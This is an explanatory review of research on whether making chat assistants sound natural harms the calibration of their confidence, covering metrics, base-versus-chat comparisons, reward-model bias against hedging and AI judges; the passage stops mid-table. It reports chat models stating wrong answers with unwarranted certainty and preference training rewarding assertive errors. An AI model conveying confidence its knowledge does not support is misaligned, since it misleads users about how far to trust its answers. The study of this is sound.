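# Conversational Naturalness and Calibrated Confidence in Language Models

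## What do natural-sounding and calibrated mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developers have trained further to hold a conversation. Developers want that conversation to sound natural, which means fluent, often friendly, and informal when the user is informal. They also want users to know how much to trust each answer, since assistants still make factual mistakes and a wrong answer can read exactly like a correct one. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers disagree about whether making text sound natural harms calibration, partly because "natural" and "confident" each have several meanings.

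A reply's tone and confidence can vary separately. If a user asks for the capital of Malawi, an assistant could reply "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." It could also reply "Happy to help! It's Lilongwe," which is chattier but equally confident. Adding "I think" and "I'm not certain," as in "Happy to help! I think it's Lilongwe, but I'm not certain," lowers the confidence without making the reply less chatty. A reply can also be stiff and doubtful, as in "The capital of Malawi is probably Lilongwe."

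Naturalness and calibration are not quite independent, though. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) use the same question to illustrate degrees of human-like tone, and rank "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" as more human-like than the flat statement. A hedge (wording that weakens a claim) can by itself make text sound like a person talking.

### Four quantities

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, as checked against an answer key. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds, in words or numbers. Perceived confidence is how sure a reader thinks the model is. Internal confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct. It is the hardest to measure because it does not appear in the text.

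Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, separate explicit measures, where an experimenter asks the model how sure it is, from implicit ones, where the experimenter infers this from the model's probabilities. A model's statement about its own certainty is generated text, so it counts as expressed confidence. To measure internal confidence on a multiple-choice question, experimenters read the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D. On an open question, they can show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the new answers contradict the original. These estimates may not agree. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that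 a claim's probability is divided among all the sentences that express it, so a low probability for one sentence may mean only that the claim can be worded in many ways.

Any two of the four can differ. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports mismatches between accuracy and internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 assigned more probability to their multiple-choice answers than their accuracy warranted, while a GPT-4o model was somewhat underconfident on trivia.

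When a model's wrong answers sound like its right ones, readers can't use its expressed confidence to judge its accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, though this slightly overstates the problem because the coders did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges. A more informative measure from the study is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a confidence signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' spontaneous wording scored 0.56, where a coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

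A model's internal and expressed confidence differ when it states an answer without hedging but would contradict it on the next attempt, or when it hedges an answer it would repeat every time. Expressed and perceived confidence differ because readers interpret the same words differently. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and models convey doubt, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

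The two remaining pairs compare the reader's confidence with the model's probabilities and with the truth. In an illustration from Steyvers and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its answer but writes a confident explanation that leaves the reader 95% sure. In their experiments, participants who saw only the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities reached about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so they contained information about correctness that the explanations did not convey.

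### Scoring calibration

The commonest measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

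$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and zero for the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.10. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds a squared error of 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 25. Each right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 24. The Brier score is the combined total of 49 divided by 200 answers, or 0.245.

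Now suppose the model had stated 65% confidence in all 200 answers. It got 130 right, so its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score would fall to 0.2275. Both measures would improve, but the user would lose the only clue about which answers were more likely to be right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also use a model that always states 60% to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures discrimination directly. Counting ties as half, the AUC is about 0.55 for the original 200 answers and exactly 0.5 when every answer is stated at 65%.

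A model with weak discrimination has to withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They argue that such a model should give the doubtful answers but word them as doubtful.

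### Faithful expression

Calibration compares confidence with the truth. A different standard compares what a model writes with its own internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed it in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, and Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, apply it sentence by sentence. For a response with *L* sentences:

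$$F=1-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(s_l)-\mathrm{conf}(s_l)\bigr|$$

Here dec is the decisiveness of a sentence, which is the probability a reader would assign to its claim from the wording alone. Conf is the model's internal confidence in that claim. Liu and Cohan estimate conf by sampling 20 more responses to the same question and having another model check how many contradict the sentence.

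The 2024 paper uses a two-sentence reply about Barack Obama. The first sentence says without hedging that he is an American politician, and the second gives his birth year as 1961 but hedges it with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Suppose the politician sentence has a decisiveness of 1, the birth-year sentence has 0.5, and none of the model's 20 fresh responses contradict the politician claim. If half of them contradict 1961, both gaps are zero and the reply scores 1. If all 20 agree on 1961, the birth-year gap is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.75. Replacing the hedged sentence with "He was born in 1961" would reverse the two scores. Needless hedging and missing hedging therefore both lower the score. A model that never hedges averages 0.5 when questions are spread evenly over all levels of internal confidence, so the baseline is 0.5 rather than zero.

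Decisiveness links expressed and perceived confidence because its definition includes a reader. It describes how a typical reader takes the wording, while perceived confidence is what an actual person believes after reading the whole reply, including the greeting. In practice, a judge model stands in for the typical reader. Liu and Cohan found that their judge closely matched people on stock phrases, giving "probably" 0.68 against a human median of 0.70, and "almost certain" 0.93 against 0.95. Its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.68 on 800 longer and more varied texts, so faithfulness scores for ordinary prose deserve more caution than scores for one-line answers.

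A faithful answer can be wrong. A model that flatly states the same false date 20 times out of 20 scores 1 for faithfulness, and only better knowledge will fix the error. Conversely, Lin and colleagues note that a model could be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, in which case its words would match the truth without reflecting anything about its own state.

### What "natural" covers

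Naturalness has at least four parts. Fluency means that text is grammatical, runs smoothly and is easy to read, which can be true even of a tax form. Conversational register is the style of talk rather than of documents, with contractions, short sentences, "you" and "I". Human-likeness is how much the text seems to come from a particular person rather than an impersonal source. Warmth is how much the wording leads a reader to infer friendliness and good intent. Text can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a shouted insult is conversational and human-like but not warm.

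Cheng and colleagues built a way to put numbers on human-likeness and warmth. Their human-likeness metric, HumT, places a phrase naming a speaker in front of a text and uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to compute how probable the combination is. It does this for phrases that suggest a person, "He said" and "She said", and for one that suggests a thing, "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

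$$T(s)=\log\frac{P_{+}(s)}{P_{-}(s)}$$

"Hello!" gets a positive score because the text GPT-2 learned from attributes "hello" to people far more often than to objects. A string of computer code gets a negative score. SocioT uses the same formula with different phrases. To measure warmth, it compares phrases that name a friend, lover, mentor or idol, such as "The friend said", with phrases that name a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator, such as "The stranger said". Other sets of phrases measure social closeness, status and gender.

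Four student annotators, who already knew the project, checked the scores against their own reading. They agreed with one another substantially on human-likeness and moderately on warmth, and the metrics followed their labels. Across model outputs, HumT correlated with social closeness at 0.87 and with warmth at only 0.45, which is a good reason to keep human-likeness and warmth apart: an intervention that raises one may do little to the other. (On the whole, people in the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined chose the less human-like replies.)

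The metrics measure tone only in English, using a model that largely reflects American usage. The features most typical of high HumT scores include the pronoun "I" and auxiliary verbs, which are also common in hedges such as "I think" and "it might be." A model that learned to express doubt in the first person would probably score as more human-like for that reason alone, and one trained to lower its HumT score might lose some of its hedges along with its pleasantries.

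### From text predictor to assistant

To build an assistant, developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, most of it from the web. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully.

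The next stage is preference training, in which raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices and then adjust the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Some developers add character training, which consists of further rounds of training on examples or comparisons that favour a steady personality, such as one that is curious, candid and kind.

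Language models seem to acquire their tone largely in the training that follows the base model. Cheng and colleagues found that assistants' replies score as more human-like than web text, which they attribute to this later training, but less human-like than people's replies to the same prompts. The comparison with web text cannot settle the cause, because most web pages are not conversations and would score lower anyway. Later training may also worsen calibration. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that base models have well-calibrated signals that later training degrades, and Steyvers and Peters suggest that raters' dislike of uncertain answers is one reason assistants seldom voice doubt.

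### Why the two aims might collide

People hedge to be polite as well as to express doubt. Someone who says "It might rain" is usually unsure, but a person can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" politely while having no doubt. Ulmer and colleagues gather evidence that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status, when the consequences are serious, and when they want to avoid blame for a mistake. People also strengthen claims to persuade, using boosters such as "I am sure that".

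*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes the standard example from medicine, in which doctors call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and save "probably" for cases where they are quite certain. According to politeness theory, as set out in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, speakers giving bad news want to protect feelings or reputations as well as inform, so they change the probability they state. But in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (2023), participants managed the awkwardness with the markers that people put before an unwelcome reply and did not add explicit hedges. People may therefore hedge out of politeness less automatically in spontaneous speech than the theory implies.

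Kindness can also make speakers sound too confident. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* starts from the fact that considerate speakers exaggerate ("Your dress looks great!") and sometimes say false things, because they want to be kind as well as accurate. Someone who hopes to hear that a business plan is sound will find "it's sound" kinder than "it may be sound". An assistant that learns from human conversation and approval could pick up both habits, hedging when it has no reason for doubt and sounding sure when it should be doubtful.

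Scores for good conversation can reward hedging that doesn't reflect a model's uncertainty. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether a model's reply is open to the other person's view. The rubric awards up to four points for hedging, with phrases such as "I think", "might" and "I'm not fully sure". These points depend only on wording, so a reply can earn them whether or not the model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A developer who trained on such a score would be rewarding hedges for their social effect.

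The conflict is avoidable, because admitting uncertainty is part of ordinary cooperative talk. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged held up better. An assistant that hedged exactly where its internal confidence was low would sound natural, but its readers would still have to work out why it hedged. People can often do this with each other because they can guess at the speaker's motives. Patients frequently see through a doctor's understatement, and *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* notes that listeners tend to hear "You don't look happy" as "You look sad". A user who reads "possibly" in a chat window has only the word, and cannot tell whether it reflects internal doubt or a habit of courtesy that the model picked up in training.

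## Does turning a text predictor into a chat assistant damage its calibration?

The best-known early evidence is a calibration plot in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which compares the model's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated model would follow the diagonal. On multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model stayed close to the diagonal, but the version trained as an assistant strayed from it. Leading developers seem to have stopped publishing such results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the public reports on nine later model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most later evidence therefore comes from outside researchers who compare the base and chat versions of open-weight models.

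Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found a similar loss of calibration in the open 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2. They suggest this happens because text prediction rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs, while reinforcement learning rewards it for concentrating probability on the answer people prefer.

The researchers then asked chat models how sure they were. The companies behind ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude did not offer access to token probabilities (a token is a word or part of a word), so the researchers estimated internal confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how often the most common one appeared. On trivia, GPT-4's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for the sampled estimate. On science exam questions, asking GPT-3.5 for one guess and its probability barely reduced the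 error (0.234 against 0.256), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.065.

Much of the gain was in the overall level of the confidence scores. After the researchers rescaled both signals with a single fitted parameter, GPT-4's stated confidence on trivia had a slightly worse Brier score than the sampled estimate (0.084 against 0.077), so it was probably no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence did better on questions built around common misconceptions (0.227 against 0.362).

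The advantage of asking a model for its confidence, rather than using its token probabilities, has not held up reliably in newer open models. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was about as badly calibrated as its token probabilities on trivia (0.177 against 0.173) and nearly twice as badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions (0.201 against 0.107). Asking helped somewhat with a Qwen model of similar size.

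### Training and the chat format

A chat model differs from its base model in two respects. Training has changed its parameters, and users reach it through a chat format, in which hidden markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Earlier comparisons changed both at once. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated them in six open-weight models. They gave each base model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, as plain text ending in "Answer:", and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. They gave the chat model the same plain text, and then the same questions in the chat format. Every option's probability counted as a confidence, including those of the options the model did not choose. The calibration errors came out as follows:

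| Model | Base | Chat-trained, plain text | Chat-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, chat training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. The chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7. Brier scores worsened by 6.5 points with chat training and another 1.5 with the chat format, despite the higher accuracy.

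Individual models varied widely around the averages. Llama 3.1 70B lost about 2 points in training and Gemma 3 4B lost about 32, and in each family the larger model lost less. Results from models with 4 billion parameters may therefore overstate the damage in the much larger models that most people use.

Multiple-choice questions may also understate the role of the chat format. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and chat models 22,267 factual questions, which the models answered in their own words. The chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors (wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95) as their base models. Their accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, but that raised their total errors by at most a quarter, too little to explain the increase in confident errors.

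When the researchers removed the chat format, Mistral 7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for its base model. Llama 3 8B's fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18. Removing the format thus eliminated about half of the increase over the base model in Mistral and 85% of it in Llama. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training causes most of the harm, because the counts stayed 4 to 14 times above the base models'. Those shares of the increase are rough, because the paper gives different counts for the same model in different places (924 and 1,768 for Qwen3 8B in the chat format), but both are well above the roughly one-sixth that the chat format contributed on MMLU. This may be because a multiple-choice prompt leaves only one letter to fill in, while on an open question the format can change the whole reply.

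### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, an effect the researchers call ownership bias. To test for it, they present each of the four options for a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the first, the user asks the question, the option is placed in the assistant's turn as its answer, and the user then asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the second, a single user turn contains both the question and the option, and asks about "the answer" instead.

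Confidence was measured in three ways: the probability a model gave to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was higher when the assistant supplied the answer than when the user did, by 15.8 points on the first measure, 18.1 on the second and 26.8 on the third. Only one of the four options in each question can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total ranged from 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and from 198% to 315% when the assistant did. The gap between user and assistant answers also appeared on maths problems and open-ended questions, and in GPT-5.2, where it ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

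Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in whatever the user proposes. The researchers suggest that the model implicitly treats an answer in its own turn as well-founded, since otherwise it would have written something else. But in the multiple-choice test, the experimenters wrote those answers into the assistant's turn, and three out of four were wrong. The result therefore shows that confidence depends on whose turn an answer appears in, and perhaps on the change from "the" to "your". It is weaker evidence about answers a model has worked out itself.

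A developer can improve calibration without retraining by copying the model's reply into a user's turn and asking for a confidence score there. On MMLU, this cut the average calibration error from 0.288 to 0.190 for the probability of "true", from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages, and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. The last figure is lower than the base models' 0.340.

Some of the improvement may come simply from lower confidence overall. Because three of every four options are wrong, anything that lowers confidence across the board will improve both calibration error and the Brier score, and the researchers did not report a measure of discrimination. However, they found the largest gap in a cluster of wrong answers, where confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the assistant. A real improvement in judgement would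 produce this pattern. In either case, the remedy only gives the developer a better score and doesn't make the reply the user sees sound any less sure.

### Why a base model is calibrated at all

Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation that also suggests what chat training disrupts. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues study calibration over meanings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if that share matches how often the most common answer is right.

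The argument starts from the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a base model the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, which is right only 60% of the time. Treating all the other answers as one group, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696$$

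If it put 60% on the favourite instead, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$$

The model could thus reduce its loss without learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that training on text already makes any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn, but they have only partial proofs of this.

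How easy the adjustment is depends on how well the model can predict its own answer. To make every answer that means Paris a little less likely, it has to shift its probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires some estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris. That seems feasible for a plain factual question. It often isn't with step-by-step reasoning, because the final answer depends on working that the model has not done yet. The argument also doesn't cover preference training, which minimises a different loss and so no longer converges on a calibrated model.

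More than 650 experiments, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of open-ended questions, largely supported this. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many chat models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. Reasoning step by step made base models underconfident on maths. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though only a weak plurality of the 50 attempts produced it.

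### Which stage of training does the damage?

Fine-tuning on example conversations uses the same loss as text prediction, so on this theory it need not hurt calibration. Some experiments support this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three relatives of Mistral 7B and found that the base model and the one fine-tuned on examples were better calibrated than the one that had also been through direct preference optimisation, which was badly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training one Qwen3 chat model in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning on examples gave a calibration error of 0.034, correcting the overconfidence that earlier reinforcement learning had caused. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left models overconfident, while fine-tuning on examples left them much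 better calibrated.

Rewards help explain the difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that scoring answers only as right or wrong favours guessing over admitting doubt, and reward models that give higher scores to confident-sounding answers add to this pressure.

Results from Olmo 2, whose developers released a copy after every training stage, fit this pattern less well. Tan and colleagues measured its calibration error on trivia at 0.163 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.196 after direct preference optimisation and 0.212 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning, the supposedly harmless stage, already left the model clearly worse calibrated than its base version, and the two later stages together added only about 0.05 to the error.

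The conflicting results may be due to differences in the content of the training examples. The theory guarantees calibration only on the kind of material a model was trained on, and *Know When You're Wrong* repaired calibration using training data that covered the same tasks as the tests. Training on general-purpose conversations in which an assistant always has an answer could teach a model to answer confidently on subjects it knows little about. Fine-tuning also doesn't always hurt calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports that, for models that handle both images and text, after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

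### Does the calibrated signal survive?

Chat training might destroy the information that made the base model calibrated, or leave it in place but unused. To test this, Tan and colleagues first ran each of the chat model's replies through its base model and averaged the probabilities the base model gave to the reply's tokens. On trivia, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.031.

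They then kept only the base model's output layer, the last step, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities. To replace the rest, they trained a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's, using questions without information about which answers were right. Calibration error was 0.039, almost as low as before. For a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the map cut calibration error from 0.209 to 0.050.

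A linear map can only recombine what is already in the chat model's state, so much of the information about doubt must have survived chat training. Maps trained on one set of questions worked about as well on others, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

The recovered signal was still poor on some question sets, with errors between 0.24 and 0.41 on two harder collections, where the base models' scores were not much better. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, also seems to repair part of the damage. It fits one number, using answers already marked right or wrong, and flattens all of a model's probabilities by that amount. On trivia it gave Llama a better Brier score than the linear map did (0.170 against 0.185), which suggests that chat training had mostly inflated confidence across all answers. On MMLU the map did much better (0.150 against 0.202), and a temperature fitted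 to one set of questions worked badly on others.

People who use a commercial assistant can't inspect its internal states. They can ask the same question again, but Huang and colleagues found that 68.4% of the chat models' confident errors recurred as the same wrong answer on repeated sampling. A score based on agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51 for chat models, which is about chance.

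None of these experiments varied tone on its own. Chat training changes a model's knowledge, habits and manner of speaking all at once, and the answers that researchers scored were mostly single letters or short factual phrases, which left little room for warmth. In the closest test of style, Nakkiran and colleagues compared one-word answers with complete sentences and found base models equally well calibrated with both, so answering in sentences evidently does not by itself harm calibration. To test friendliness, researchers would need to train one copy of a chat model to be warm and another to be neutral, then compare their answers.

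## Why does training on human preferences favour sure-sounding answers?

In preference training, raters' choices shape the assistant's wording through the reward model that learns to predict them. If a rater chose reply *c* over reply *r* to prompt *x*, the reward model's usual loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,c)-R(x,r)\bigr)$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score for a reply, and σ converts the gap between two scores into the predicted chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring reply. A gap of 0 gives a predicted chance of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

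The loss depends on which reply the rater chose, not on why. If raters reject replies containing "I think" slightly more often than other replies, the reward model can learn to score those replies lower, and the assistant can learn to leave the words out, even if nobody intended this.

### Hedges lose points

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect at each step. They asked models multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to show how certain they were, and counted the hedges and boosters in the answers. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version fine-tuned on examples used more hedges than boosters, while the version trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way.

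The researchers then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones (with phrases such as "I think it's") −1.86. By the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that 99.7% of raters would choose the plain one.

Human raters were much less one-sided than the reward model. In the preference datasets behind that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and boosters in 2.95% and 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones, so their choices favour plain assertion rather than words like "definitely". The reward model may have penalised hedges more heavily partly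 because the replies in its test differed in little except the opening phrase. The replies that raters compare usually differ in many other ways, most of which matter more than a hedge.

A model that states an answer plainly still sounds sure. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

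Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. In the first group, boosters came only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, and participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. The second group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Its accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though the wording was then completely reliable. The third group saw five right answers with hedges instead, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 98%. The groups were small and the game was artificial, but in it overconfident answers harmed participants' later choices more than underconfident ones did.

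### Raters miss errors in assertive text

Raters may favour assertive replies partly because they overlook the mistakes in them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write some replies cautiously and others authoritatively. Separate groups of paid online workers rated the overall quality of 1,500 replies, marked their errors, and judged how assertive they were. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

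The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive replies. In cautious replies, the workers reported more factual errors than in replies written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't establish causation, since a better reply may also deserve to sound surer. But in a separate experiment on 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall quality scores far less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalise refusals more than factual errors.

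Their evidence on how RLHF affects an assistant is preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. The two models differ in many other respects, but Command's results suggest that raters can like a reply that doesn't sound especially sure.

### Stated confidence and newer reward models

The same bias affects confidence stated as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took replies from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line giving a confidence score out of 10. They then tested reward models on two copies of each reply, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the reply was the better or the worse one in its original pair. Assistants followed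 the same pattern, giving widely spread confidence scores before preference training and scores clustered near the top afterwards.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. In the first, they fine-tune the reward model on both copies of every reply, so that high confidence scores better on the reply raters preferred and low confidence scores better on the one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

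$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

In this formula, *r̂* is the reply's score with the confidence line removed, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward only for replies that score above average. If the average is 1, a reply that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. A reply that scores −1 gets −2.6 at 90% and 0.6 at 10%.

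Both methods gave lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with similar or better accuracy. On school maths problems, the first method cut Llama's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Neither method needs an answer key, which makes them easier to apply, but it also means that a persuasive wrong answer still earns a bonus for confidence if the reward model scores it highly. The second formula is also flawed because its adjustment is linear in *s*, so a model does best by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one, rather than an intermediate value such as 70%.

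Reward models have improved since then, but the bias has not gone away. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They define the order in which a reward model that knows the subject should score four kinds of answer:

$$r(\text{right})\ \ge\ r(\text{right, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ \ge\ r(\text{wrong})$$

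All five models violated the last step, significantly favouring a plain wrong answer over the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, is weak by current standards and did no better than chance on school maths, but the four newer models had the same bias.

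The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal states over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a "hedging direction", and subtracted it whenever the model scored a reply. Each corrected model then tended to score plain wording higher on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where it could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The reward models evidently contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty on hedging had masked it.

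A similar correction for stated confidence (low, medium or high) had less consistent results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between a reward model's favoured confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the top-ranked model on the leaderboard. Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with the corrected reward models, so it is still unknown whether such assistants would hedge in the right places.

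### AI judges

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test of five such judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a reply, and had to say whether the reply was correct. The researchers added common hedges or boosters to the replies without changing the facts. For 844 correct replies by GPT-4, the judges accepted the following shares:

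| Judge | Plain | Boosted | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

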